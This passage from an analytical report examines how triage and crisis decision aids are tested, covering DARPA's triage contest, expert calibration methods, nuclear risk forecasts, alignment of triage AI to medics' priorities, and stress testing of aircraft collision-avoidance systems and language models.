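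Epic has since overhauled the model, so these figures don't describe its current product, but the way the earlier version failed is still relevant. A later Michigan study found that its predictions were hardly better than guesswork when researchers counted only those made before doctors ordered a blood culture. Much of its apparent accuracy came from predictions made after doctors already suspected an infection.

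### Machine learning and the DARPA data contest

Newer triage aids learn from patient data instead of following a fixed list of steps. In *Multimodal Bayesian Network for Robust Assessment of Casualties in Autonomous Triage*, Rusiecki, Morales and colleagues (2025) cite a meta-analysis in which AI models generally predicted trauma outcomes better than conventional triage tools. They also report that no standard public dataset of mass-casualty incidents exists. For their entry in DARPA's robot contest, they had to build the model from rules supplied by three emergency-medicine experts.

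The DARPA Triage Challenge also included a data contest, the most ambitious replay of patient records for this purpose so far. HSToday's *Teams Developing Datasets to Support DARPA Triage Challenge* reports that teams at the University of Maryland and the University of Pittsburgh supplied the data, which follow patients from the scene through helicopter transport to the trauma centre. The collection grew from 4,230 cases in the first year to 6,061 in the second and more than 8,000 in the third, according to *DARPA Triage Challenge*, a presentation by Pamplin, the programme's manager.

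Contestants had to predict life-saving interventions, such as blood transfusions, breathing tubes and emergency surgery. In the second year, each program received a patient's data in sequence and had to predict an intervention at least five minutes before it happened. DARPA ran each program three times, once with the full medical record, once with a basic record and once with vital signs alone.

Pamplin reports how many of the nine teams passed certain levels of balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity:

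| Intervention | Above 70%, vital signs only | Above 80%, vital signs only | Above 80%, full record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood products | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Airway and breathing | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Treatment for brain injury | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Emergency surgery to limit damage | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Chest decompression | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Bleeding control | 3 | 0 | 1 |

These results are respectable but still mean many errors. If one patient in ten needs blood, a program with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity will flag 26 of every 100 patients, of whom eight will need blood and 18 won't. It will also miss two patients who need blood.

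More teams passed 80% with the full record, which included procedures and medications. Some of that improvement may come from treatment decisions already in the record. If a medic has already applied a tourniquet, a program can predict a transfusion without detecting anything the medic missed, much as Epic's model could pick up doctors' suspicions. The extra data did little for the overall leader, MSAI, though. DARPA's *Tackling Complex Data* reports that it scored 25.87 points with the full record and 25.53 with vital signs alone.

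DARPA made the test harder by leaving the data uncleaned and adding noise or removing sensors. This could show whether a program depended on complete data, as Japan's SPEEDI forecasts did, but not whether people would misread its output, as happened on the USS Vincennes, because the programs ran without human users.

### The final and its assumptions

DARPA's *Data Competition Rules* (2026) set three tasks for the final in November 2026. In "First Look", a program received up to the first five minutes of prehospital data and predicted which interventions the patient would receive, and when, up to four hours after admission. In "Continuous Alert", it received hospital data in 30-second segments and predicted interventions in the next 15 minutes, or the next hour for blood.

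For both tasks, the rules subtract what a trivial method could achieve. One measure is average precision, or AP, which is high when a program ranks the patients who received an intervention above those who did not. If a share π of patients received it, a random ranking has an AP of about π, so DARPA rescales the result to

(AP − π)/(1 − π)

A program with an AP of 0.6 for an intervention that 20% of patients received would score 0.5. For timing, the baseline is a program that always ranks earlier periods as more likely.

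"Resource Allocation" most closely resembled a real disaster. DARPA combined 50 to 250 recorded patients into an imaginary shooting or building collapse and gave the program a limited stock of beds, surgery slots, ventilators, blood and evacuation places. The setting with the fewest resources had 8 to 15 beds, at most five units of blood and no surgery. A patient counted as saved if the program assigned everything they needed or evacuated them. If the program saved nine people when the best possible allocation would have saved 12, it scored 75%.

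Patients now compete for the same resources, which addresses an important weakness of registry studies. But their conditions don't change while they wait, and the task counted for only 20% of the final score.

DARPA awarded the $1 million grand prize to a team called Disruptors and $300,000 to the runner-up, OCA-SENTINEL. Its announcement gives no scores. To win a prize, a team had to score more than 75% of what DARPA's own baseline programs scored, so a winner could score below the baseline. The prizes therefore show which teams did best, but not how often their programs would be wrong. The contest was also not an external validation, because the test patients came from the same collection as the training patients.

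### Treatment received and treatment needed

The contest's reference answers are based on the care doctors gave. DARPA acknowledges that nobody can know how a patient would have responded to different care, and its rules treat the resources a patient received as a stand-in for what the patient needed to survive. But doctors at a well-stocked trauma centre may give blood or insert a breathing tube as a precaution. If 100 patients received a breathing tube and 20 of them would have been fine without one, a program that judged need perfectly would select only the other 80, and the scoring would count 20 misses. A program that copied the doctors' caution would get a perfect score, but in a disaster it would recommend using up ventilators on people who could do without them.

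The records can also miss real needs. A patient whose internal bleeding nobody noticed may have no transfusion on file. Survival is an equally problematic reference answer, because prompt treatment changes it. If surgeons save a woman with a torn artery within 20 minutes, the registry lists her as a survivor. A program trained to predict deaths may then learn that patients like her are at low risk, even though their survival depends on being treated first.

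Another problem is that DARPA's allocation task counts patients who died during their original care as impossible to save and therefore in need of no resources, because care in a disaster would be no better. This makes sense for many hopeless injuries, but some of those patients may have died because treatment started late or a doctor made a mistake, and an aid that noticed the danger sooner might have saved them. The rule would have counted the only two truly red patients in the California train crash as needing no resources. A program would therefore have received no credit for identifying them, although Kahn and colleagues credited START with doing so.

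Clinicians could review the files and decide which interventions were necessary, although they would sometimes disagree. Hospital records might also give some evidence of how waiting affects patients. When several badly injured people arrive within an hour, some wait longer than they would have on a quiet night. Comparing them with similar patients from quiet nights could show which injuries get worse fastest. Researchers would have to account for staff usually treating the sickest first. Even a busy night at a trauma centre is also very different from a disaster with 250 casualties.

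## Expert judgement as evidence

When clinicians review trauma files to decide which treatments were necessary, their judgements become the standard for testing a triage aid, and those judgements can be wrong too. Testers of emergency aids use experts in three ways, each with its own kind of error.

Experts may estimate a probability that nobody can measure, such as the chance of a nuclear attack in the next ten years or the prior belief in a reliability calculation. A single outcome can't show that a forecast of 5% was wrong, but many forecasts can reveal the error, for example if events that an expert rated at 5% happen 20% of the time.

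Experts may also supply reference answers. A panel that decides a casualty can wait is wrong about a fact if the casualty then bleeds to death. But no later event can settle whether to treat a wounded attacker before a less badly wounded victim. A panel's answer to that question is misleading if other equally qualified panels would have chosen differently.

Finally, experts may judge whether a test scenario is realistic. They can err by approving a scenario that lacks something the real emergency will contain, or by rejecting one that could happen.

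### Cooke's classical model

In the 1980s, the mathematician Roger Cooke developed the best-known method for scoring experts. Hanea and Nane (2021) explain how it works in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*. Experts answer the questions of interest, called target questions, and calibration questions from the same field. The analyst knows the answers to the calibration questions, or soon will, but the experts don't.

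For each quantity, an expert gives three numbers: a low value that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a median, and a high value that the truth has a 5% chance of exceeding. These numbers divide the scale into four intervals, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Call these expected shares p₁ to p₄, and call the shares that the expert actually achieved on M calibration questions s₁ to s₄. The analyst calculates

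2M × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

which is zero for a perfect match and grows as the two sets of shares diverge. The calibration score is the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a result at least this bad through luck, which the analyst reads from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. A high score is good.

Calibration alone would reward vague experts. Someone who says that between 1% and 99% of hospital staff will reach work after an earthquake is rarely wrong but does not help planners. The information score therefore rewards narrow ranges. If rᵢ is the share of the whole scale that an interval covers, the score for one question is Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/rᵢ), and the analyst averages it over the questions. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of their calibration and information scores (Colson and Cooke, 2017, *Cross validation for the classical model of structured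 expert judgment*). Experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight, and the analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the best-scoring combination.

Suppose three experts answer ten calibration questions about percentages. Expert A's ranges typically cover 60% of the scale, B's 30% and C's 10%, which gives information scores of roughly 0.2, 0.8 and 1.8. The example uses a cut-off of 0.05.

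| | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values in the four intervals | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 1, 6, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.002 |
| Information score | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Product | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.004 |
| Weight | 35% | 65% | 0% |

C is precise but overconfident, since six of the ten true values fell outside C's ranges when only one should have. B gets more weight than A because B's ranges are half as wide as A's and still contained eight of the ten values.

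Now the analyst asks what share of hospital staff would reach work after a large earthquake. All three experts give a median of 50%, with ranges of 20–80% for A, 35–65% for B and 45–55% for C. If the probability is spread evenly within each interval, the chance that fewer than 40% of staff arrive is 35% under A's answer, 20% under B's and about 4% under C's. The weighted combination gives 25%, while a simple average gives 20%.

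C's calibration score follows from the formula above. A's and B's come from Hanea and Nane, who warn against reading much into the gap between 0.83 and 0.39. In their version, A and B gave identical ranges and differed only in four medians. With ten questions, 0.83 is the highest possible score, and the chi-squared distribution is a poor approximation. A's calibration nevertheless counts about twice as much as B's in the weights. The method is much better at identifying a poorly calibrated expert like C than at ranking well-calibrated ones.

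### Cross-validation

A proper test of the method would compare its answers to the target questions with the true values, but Colson and Cooke note that analysts rarely learn those values, which is why they needed experts. Researchers instead calculate the weights from some of the calibration questions and test the weighted combination of the experts' answers on the rest.

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, tested weighted combinations of experts' judgements using 49 panels with 530 experts and 580 calibration questions. They calculated the weights from 80% of each panel's questions and repeated the test for every possible choice of that 80%. The weighted combination had a better average score than the equally weighted one in 42 of the 49 panels. Its advantage came from narrower ranges, since its average calibration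 score was lower, at 0.43 against 0.54.

The weights also improved single best estimates, which the scores don't directly reward. The usual shortcut of averaging the experts' medians produced errors about 1.65 times as large as those of the best weighted method.

Earlier tests were less favourable to performance weights. In Clemen's, they did better in nine of 14 panels, which could easily be luck, and Lin and Cheng found no significant advantage across 40 panels. Both tests removed one question at a time, recalculated the weights and predicted the missing answer. Colson and Cooke argue that this procedure is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert says that a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads, another says 20%, and the coin lands heads and tails equally often. The experts deserve equal weight, and their average is the correct 50%. If the analyst removes one tail, the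 remaining tosses favour the first expert by four to one, and the weighted average gives the missing tail only a 32% chance.

That criticism is fair, although Cooke invented the method and has a stake in the result. A different test supports the idea that some experts are better than others. Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers within each panel a thousand times, so that each imaginary expert had a random mix of real people's answers. If experts differed only by luck, about two of the 49 real panels should have had average calibration scores above the 95th percentile of their shuffled versions, but twenty did.

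In the same data, about three quarters of the 530 experts failed the calibration test at the usual 5% level. A developer who asks one eminent specialist how often an aid will fail is therefore likely to get an overconfident or otherwise poorly calibrated answer. Averaging the answers of more specialists may not solve this. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, finds that experts' best guesses sometimes miss by so much that the average may not converge as the panel grows.

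### Political forecasters

Most of Cooke's panels covered subjects such as volcanoes, infections and public health grants. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, a 2019 draft by the same three researchers, lists only one panel each on terrorism, political violence and geopolitics. The US Defense Intelligence Agency adopted expert probabilities in 1976 but dropped them a few years later because nobody had validated them, according to Cooke and colleagues.

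Much of the better evidence on political forecasts comes from tournaments that the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, ran from 2011 to 2015. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, chose a small group of "superforecasters" from thousands of volunteers for their accuracy. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) report in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* that the superforecasters outperformed experts and intelligence analysts, but that most of the evidence for such skill concerns events one to six months ahead.

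Williams and colleagues asked 110 nuclear specialists, 41 superforecasters and 401 members of the public for the probability that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045:

| Group | Median | Middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear specialists | 5% | 1% to 18.5% |
| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.15% to 2.3% |
| Public | 10% | 1% to 35% |

The specialists' median estimate, spread over 21 years, is about 0.24% a year, and the superforecasters' is about 0.05%. Other estimates are hard to compare because they define the event differently. Specialists' answers to a 2005 survey by Senator Richard Lugar implied a 2.2% annual chance of a nuclear attack. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, combined several sources into a 1.1% annual chance of nuclear war. A group of 13 experienced forecasters in Metaculus' *Russia-Ukraine Conflict* put the chance that a full-scale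 nuclear war would begin in 2022 at 0.35%. According to *Nuclear war as a global catastrophic risk*, such estimates rest largely on intuition and range from zero to certainty.

This spread matters for a warning aid because the share of its attack reports that are correct is nearly proportional to how often attacks happen. If specialists disagreed about the attack rate as much as they do about the 2045 catastrophe, that share would vary by a factor of about 18 across the middle half of their answers.

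Discussion doesn't seem to narrow the gap between specialists and superforecasters much. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a tournament on threats to humanity's survival in which the two groups debated for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments. Neither group materially changed the other's views.

The nuclear specialists disagreed about the direction of some effects. When Williams and colleagues asked how an accidental nuclear detonation would change the risk of catastrophe, 49% of the specialists raised their estimate, but about 15% of all participants lowered theirs, mainly because the shock might lead governments to take precautions.

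### From answerable questions to unprecedented ones

The superforecasters have the better record, but the outcome in 2045 will hardly show whether their estimate of 1% was more accurate than 5%. If there is no catastrophe, an observer who began with no preference between the two estimates should move only to 51:49 in favour of 1%. It would take 73 such independent questions, all ending without a catastrophe, to make the lower estimate 20 times as well supported as the higher one.

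Since nobody can wait that long, Williams and colleagues instead used reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for predicting the median specialist's forecast. They cite evidence that this method can produce forecasts as accurate as those of people rewarded for being right. But if the specialists all share a mistaken assumption, the method rewards participants for reproducing it.

Some errors in expert judgement can be found without knowing the outcome. For example, it is inconsistent for a participant to lower their estimate of the risk both if Iran acquires a nuclear weapon and if it doesn't, since one of the two must happen. Williams and colleagues dropped answers that broke this kind of rule or contradicted the participant's written reasons. They dropped fewer than 5% of the forecasts, but 50 of the 151 specialists and superforecasters had at least one removed. A developer can check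 a decision aid for the same inconsistencies.

The classical model has a similar limit, because it assumes that experts who do well on the calibration questions will also do well on the target questions. Hanea and Nane see no reason to expect skill at one type of task to transfer to another, and they cite two studies in which experts who were better at estimating single quantities tended to be worse at estimating how quantities depend on each other. Cooke and colleagues also warn that their results might not extend to the target questions if the differences between experts came from something peculiar to the calibration questions.

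For a nuclear crisis, an analyst could ask experts calibration questions such as how many missiles North Korea will test next year or how many Russian aircraft NATO will intercept. Good answers require knowledge of routine military behaviour. But the target question might be whether a leader who believes an attack is under way will wait for confirmation from a second radar, and no one has watched a leader make that decision during a real attack. Two specialists could agree about every missile test and still give probabilities of war that differ by a factor of a hundred. The standard method also deals with continuous quantities. There is a version for yes-or-no events, but Hanea and Nane say it has few applications and needs many more calibration questions.

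How a question divides the possibilities can also determine the answer. In an online exchange about the risk of nuclear escalation in Ukraine, Peter and Josh object to starting from outcomes that seem equally likely. If the only outcomes are "contained" and "large-scale war", each starts at 50%. If a forecaster splits containment into five cases, such as a one-off accident or use on a single battlefield, large-scale war starts at 17%. The forecaster's calibration on missile tests would not show which division is better.

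The carry-over is more plausible where experts get feedback from the emergency itself. Cooke's method supported decisions on the Caribbean island of Montserrat from 1995 to 2018, during a volcanic eruption that lasted long enough to produce a lot of data on the experts' performance. A mass-casualty aid could similarly draw on trauma surgeons, who regularly learn which of their patients deteriorated.

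### Judging whether a scenario is realistic

Experts usually write or review the scenarios in a test, as two specialists in international relations did for the Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark. Their approval is most useful for details they know from experience. For example, a medic can say that nobody would have a blood test result two minutes after an explosion, and a radar operator can say that a simulated display is too clean.

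Expert judgement is much less useful for finding what everyone has overlooked. A panel that reviewed the Soviet satellite system before 1983 would probably have approved scenarios that left out sunlight on high clouds, because the system's designers were also experts and had not foreseen it. A panel would also have had no reason to ask about the chip that failed at NORAD in 1980. Reviewers might have done better with Patriot, since a specialist on Iraq's weapons could have noticed that the software's criteria covered missiles Iraq was not thought to have. A display specialist might have objected that the large screens on the Vincennes did not show altitude.

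Testers could measure how well a panel judges plausibility by mixing descriptions of real but little-known incidents with invented ones and counting how many of the real ones the panel rejects as far-fetched. In 1978, many officers might have rejected a scenario in which a software test appeared on the live warning display and nobody could work out how. If a panel rejects several real incidents, testers should give little weight to its opinion that a complication left out of the test is too unlikely to include.

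### Panels of doctors as reference answers

Germany's Federal Office of Civil Protection and Disaster Assistance maintains a set of written mass-casualty cases for testing triage methods. Each case describes a patient's vital signs, pain, injuries and state of consciousness. A group of experienced emergency physicians assigned each patient to a category in several stages, and researchers use the physicians' consensus as the "gold standard".

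Del Tedesco, Sieg and colleagues (2026), in *A novel laypeople mass-casualty assessment algorithm*, used these cases to test two established German methods and a new one for bystanders. One established method, mSTaRT (a modified version of START), overtriaged 15% of patients and undertriaged 10%, so its triage matched the physicians' for about 75%. Its Cohen's kappa, the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, was 0.57. The other established method, PRIOR, overtriaged 24% and undertriaged 5.5%.

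These figures measure how far the methods differ from the panel. They can't show which was right, because the patients are hypothetical and have no outcomes. If the physicians were too willing to let people wait, some of what was counted as overtriage by PRIOR was correct.

Del Tedesco and colleagues also don't report how often the physicians disagreed before reaching consensus, although that would help to interpret a kappa of 0.57. Figures for expert disagreement are easier to find in the nuclear studies. For example, the two specialists behind the Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark disagreed on how to classify eight of the models' 40 alternative proposals.

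Suppose three doctors decide whether each casualty needs immediate care, each is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority will be right in about 90% of cases. If an aid is scored against the majority's decisions, one that is always right will appear to be wrong in about 10% of cases, while one that copies the panel's mistakes will get a perfect score. The test therefore can't identify an aid that is better than the panel. If the doctors all learned from the same textbook, their mistakes will overlap and the majority will be right less often.

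A tester can avoid some of this by keeping each doctor's answer. Where nine out of ten doctors agree, an aid that disagrees with them probably has a fault, and the tester can look at the case again. Where they split five to five, neither answer should count as an error, and the tester may want to check whether the aid tells its user that the case is disputed.

### In the Moment

DARPA's In the Moment programme deals with these disputed cases. It measures how closely an AI's choices match the priorities of a particular person, instead of asking a panel for one answer. Turek (2024) explains in *DARPA’s In the Moment (ITM) Program* that the programme defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate difficult decisions to the system, whereas trust is usually based on technical measures such as error rates.

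In *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024) tested whether models could adopt different priorities in triage. They wrote 62 scenarios, each with several defensible choices, about six attributes, including fairness, risk aversion and how strictly someone follows protocol. Whoever wrote a scenario labelled each choice as high or low on an attribute, and at least one other researcher reviewed the labels. The best model, a version of Llama 2, made the choice that matched its instructions 83% of the time when told to be high on an attribute and 86% when told to be low. Without instructions, its choices matched each label about half the time. Hu and colleagues call this measure "alignment accuracy", but a model can score well on it while recommending opposite treatments for the same patient under different instructions.

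The programme then tested whether medics trust a system that shares their priorities. McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, report results from 64 military medical participants, most of them recruited as combat medics. The tests covered four attributes:

- how far someone favours patients who were not to blame for the situation
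- how far they favour patients from their own unit
- how much they protect their own safety
- whether they search for more casualties or stay with the current ones

Each participant first answered questions that measured these attributes. The researchers then showed them the triage decisions of an AI closely aligned with their answers, a misaligned one and an unmodified baseline, and asked how much they trusted each.

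Participants trusted aligned systems more, but the relationship was weak. The correlation between alignment and trust was 0.22 when the systems varied on one attribute and 0.23 when they varied on several, so alignment accounted for only about 5% of the variation in trust.

When participants had to delegate to either the aligned AI or the baseline, they chose the aligned one 85% of the time. This is compatible with the previous, much weaker-sounding result, because a slight preference is enough to decide a forced choice. Participants also could not choose a human colleague or keep the decision themselves, so the result does not mean that medics would hand over 85% of their decisions. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026), an account by one of the developers, also uses the 85% figure, but as DARPA's target for the share of decisions that people delegate in the second phase,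 up from 60% in the first.

Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) used the programme's tools in trials at Colchester and Brize Norton in October 2025, as its *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* describes. Researchers measured participants' priorities, including how much weight they gave to a patient's likely quality and length of life, in desktop scenarios and then in virtual reality. Participants decided whether they would delegate to a lead medic whose priorities either matched or clashed with their own, and learned only afterwards that the medic was an AI.

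Hiding the AI separates the effect of shared priorities from the effect of people's attitudes to machines. It also means the trials can't show whether medics would delegate to something they knew was a machine. Dstl published its account in March 2026 without numerical results.

Neither agreement nor willingness to delegate makes a decision correct, which is the obvious objection to the whole approach. A medic who favours soldiers from their own unit may trust an aid that does the same, and a stranger with a worse wound will then wait longer. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine who is treated first, so it prohibits that preference where injuries differ in urgency. Officers in earlier emergencies also misplaced their trust when they believed the false reports.

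The programme's reply is that it studies decisions with no agreed right answer. McVay and colleagues describe the goal as "AI beyond competence", which implies that competence has to come first. The reply is a good one for real ties. If two patients have equally urgent wounds and only one can go on the helicopter, survival records can't settle who should go, but someone still has to choose. An aid that follows the responsible medic's priorities is then easier to defend than one that follows the priorities a language model learned in training. Two medics at the same site could still get opposite recommendations for the same patients, so a military might prefer to set one policy for everyone.

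But the aid first has to recognise that the two wounds are equally urgent, which is a factual judgement. If it mistakes a patient with internal bleeding for a stable one, it will use the medic's priorities to choose between patients who are not equally urgent. The alignment score doesn't measure whether the aid judges urgency correctly, but developers can test this against patients' outcomes.

Shared priorities might even make such mistakes harder to catch. To find out, researchers could plant the same medical error in an aligned and a misaligned aid and count how many medics noticed it in each. McVay and colleagues don't report such a test. DARPA's *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (2023) describes a planned second phase of the programme on mass-casualty triage, where the test would matter most, but according to Kitware the second phase is about cybersecurity.

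## Stress testing and the search for rare failures

Experts who review a test can object only to the gaps they notice. A stress test depends less on their foresight because it searches for conditions under which the aid fails instead of sampling ordinary ones. Sampling can show how often an aid fails, but it may take thousands of cases to produce a single failure. Searching finds failures much faster, but it doesn't show how often the aid fails under ordinary conditions, since a tester who picks only hard cases can make a good aid look unreliable.

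### Faults and perturbed inputs

In fault injection, engineers deliberately break part of a system and watch what happens to the rest. They might cut a radar feed, freeze a clock or change digits in a message between two computers. They don't have to know what could cause such a fault in service, only that it could happen.

A tester can also perturb an input, which means changing it in a way that shouldn't affect the answer. A casualty's priority should be the same whether the file gives their temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. An aid can pass this kind of test and still fail another. In *RISED*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran such checks on clinical prediction models. On 99,492 hospital records of people with diabetes, writing the same clinical facts in a different form hardly ever changed a decision, but moving the threshold above which the model flags a patient, which hospitals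 do routinely, changed up to 49% of decisions.

The worst result, 64%, came from a health survey that had dropped its questions on high blood pressure and cholesterol that year. The missing inputs may explain the result, but that survey also covered different patients and a different disease from the others.

Someone testing a language model first has to run the same prompt several times, because the models in the Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark often changed their answers to an identical prompt.

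### Importance sampling

Fault injection might show that a warning aid often fails when it loses a satellite feed. How much that matters depends on how often the feed fails. Importance sampling makes a rare event common in the test and then gives each result less weight to compensate. If an event x makes up a share p(x) of real alerts and a share q(x) of test alerts, each result counts p(x)/q(x) times. After N tests, the estimated failure rate is

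(1/N) × Σ fᵢ × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

where fᵢ is 1 if the aid failed test i and 0 if it didn't.

Suppose the feed is down for 1 in 1,000 real alerts, and the tester takes it down for half of 1,000 simulated ones:

| | Feed lost | Feed intact |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real alerts, p | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| Share of test alerts, q | 50% | 50% |
| Weight, p/q | 0.002 | 1.998 |
| Failures | 100 of 500 | 0 of 500 |
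| Weighted failures | 0.2 | 0 |

The estimated failure rate is 0.2/1,000, or one failure in 5,000 alerts. An ordinary sample of 1,000 alerts would have had an 82% chance of containing no failures, and collecting 100 failures would have taken about 500,000 alerts.

The estimate is good only for failures that involve a lost feed. A single failure with the feed intact would have raised the estimate elevenfold. By the rule for clean demands, 500 successes are still consistent with a failure rate of 0.6% in those ordinary conditions. The result also depends on p, which the test can't measure. If an attacker jams the satellite link, the feed may be down for most alerts in a real crisis, and a weight based on peacetime records will be far too small.

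### Adaptive stress testing

Some failures need several things to happen in the right order, and the tester may not know which sequence to make common. In adaptive stress testing, a learning algorithm searches for it. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, describe how this works. The system under test runs in a simulator. At each step the algorithm chooses a disturbance, such as a gust of wind or a turn by another aircraft, and it receives a reward according to three rules:

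- For each disturbance x, the reward is log p(x), so improbable disturbances cost more.
- If the run ends without a failure, the algorithm loses d points, where d measures how far the run was from a failure.
- If the run ends in a failure, the algorithm receives a fixed bonus.

The penalty d guides early attempts towards a failure. Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so once the algorithm has found a failure, it can increase its reward only by finding a more probable way to reach one. This is useful because almost any system fails if conditions are strange enough. No self-driving car can avoid an oncoming driver who swerves into its lane at the last moment, so engineers learn little from that failure.

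The algorithm searches for the single most probable path to failure. It does not add up the probabilities of all the paths to failure, so it can't replace importance sampling for estimating a failure rate.

### TCAS II and the Überlingen collision

Aircraft collision avoidance is the best precedent for testing a decision aid for a rare emergency. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, or TCAS II, tracks nearby aircraft and tells the pilot to climb, descend or hold a vertical speed, typically 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision. When both aircraft carry TCAS II, their systems exchange messages to avoid sending them in the same vertical direction.

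Engineers validated TCAS II partly with simulated encounters based on radar recordings, comparing the risk of collision with and without it. The simulations usually assumed that pilots would comply with its advice within a few seconds. In the early 1980s, Piedmont Airlines also carried the equipment for about 900 hours on scheduled flights, with the displays hidden from the pilots, while observers recorded what it would have advised.

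On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo aircraft, both with working collision-avoidance systems (TCAS), were converging at the same altitude near Überlingen in southern Germany. A Swiss air traffic controller told the Tupolev to descend. Seconds later, TCAS told the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's crew noticed and discussed the contradiction but kept following the controller. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board, according to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) from the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency.

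The two TCAS units had given compatible advice, and the aircraft would almost certainly have missed each other if both crews had followed it. The investigators criticised the Swiss air traffic company most heavily, but FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that they also found the international rules on responding to TCAS advice ambiguous. Countries and manufacturers had interpreted the rules differently. A simulation in which every pilot obeys TCAS could not have exposed that problem.

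International rules now require pilots to follow TCAS even when a controller says otherwise. A later software version, 7.1, is also better at reversing its advice when one aircraft moves the wrong way.

### ACAS X

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed a successor, ACAS X, which the standards body RTCA accepted in September 2018. Its testers could draw on a statistical model of how aircraft meet, which MIT Lincoln Laboratory had built from radar data covering the whole of US airspace. They counted a near collision whenever two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. Lee and colleagues give results for three sets of simulated encounters:

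| Set of encounters | Number | Near collisions per 100,000, TCAS | Near collisions per 100,000, ACAS X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lincoln Laboratory model | 5,956,128 | 21.8 | 17.4 |
| SAVAL | 75,173,906 | 43.6 | 36.3 |
| SA01 | 100,000 | 4,106 | 1,873 |

The SA01 set covers situations in which the system has to reverse its advice, which engineers knew was a weakness from real events such as Überlingen. ACAS X also issued 52% fewer alerts than TCAS on another set of encounters, so it was not safer simply because it warned more often.

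Random simulation can show which of two systems is safer overall, but it is an inefficient way to find out how the safer one fails. Lee and colleagues therefore ran adaptive stress tests on prototypes of ACAS X. The search started from 100 encounters between two aircraft and found near collisions in 18 of them. Random simulation with the same computing time found none. Because the algorithm was steering the aircraft towards near collisions, the 18% is not a failure rate.

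In several of the 18 cases, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded. A pilot who had been above the other aircraft then began to climb from below it. The search also found near collisions in 25 of 100 encounters between three aircraft. In some of these, all three received the same instruction. The aircraft coordinate in pairs, and under rare conditions each can receive conflicting messages from the other two. The developers already knew about this flaw and were working on it, which suggests that the search was finding real problems.

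Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side and rewarded the algorithm when only one of them failed. From 2,700 starting points, they found 28 paths on which ACAS X had a near collision and TCAS did not. With the roles reversed, they found 39. Some of the 28 came from a deliberate trade-off. ACAS X waits longer before it alerts, which avoids unnecessary warnings but leaves less time when aircraft are climbing or descending fast. When a new language model replaces an old one in a decision aid, a developer could use the same comparison to find cases that only the new one gets wrong.

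A search that finds no failure is weaker evidence than one that does. The algorithm found no near collision in the other 82 two-aircraft encounters, and Lee and colleagues could not tell whether none was possible or the algorithm had missed one.

### Why collision avoidance was easier to test

A simulator can calculate where two aircraft will be ten seconds after one starts to climb, because the equations for their motion are known. There are no comparable equations for predicting what a government will do ten minutes after its adversary raises its alert level.

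Radars record near encounters between aircraft every day, so engineers can estimate how often aircraft approach each other at a given angle and speed. Importance sampling and adaptive stress testing both need these probabilities. There are too few nuclear crises on record to estimate the equivalent probabilities for them. An opponent who knows an aid's weaknesses can also exploit them, so the natural probability of an unusual combination of signals doesn't predict how often it will occur.

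Aviation has a clear definition of failure, which is that two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The distance between them also measures how close they came to failure. Someone who stress-tests crisis advice can't count every escalation as a failure, because raising the alert level is sometimes right. It is also hard to say what would count as halfway to a bad recommendation, so a search algorithm would have little to guide it.

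These objections apply less to sensor checking. Missiles also follow known physics, and in a simulator it is clear when a launch report is false. A search could vary cloud, sun angle, jamming and lost data until a warning aid reported an attack that wasn't there. The probabilities would be rough, but engineers would have a list of failures to fix.

### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

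A language model may give a dangerous answer so rarely that a test with a thousand prompts never produces one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to forecast such answers from a small test. They exploit the fact that a model's answers vary from run to run, so that a prompt which received a safe answer may still have a small chance of receiving an unsafe one. Their method has four steps:

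1. Estimate this chance, p, for each test prompt, either by sampling many answers or from the probabilities that the model assigns to particular words.
2. Convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), and keep the ten highest scores.
3. Fit a straight line that relates these scores to the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring at least as high.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n to forecast the worst of n prompts.

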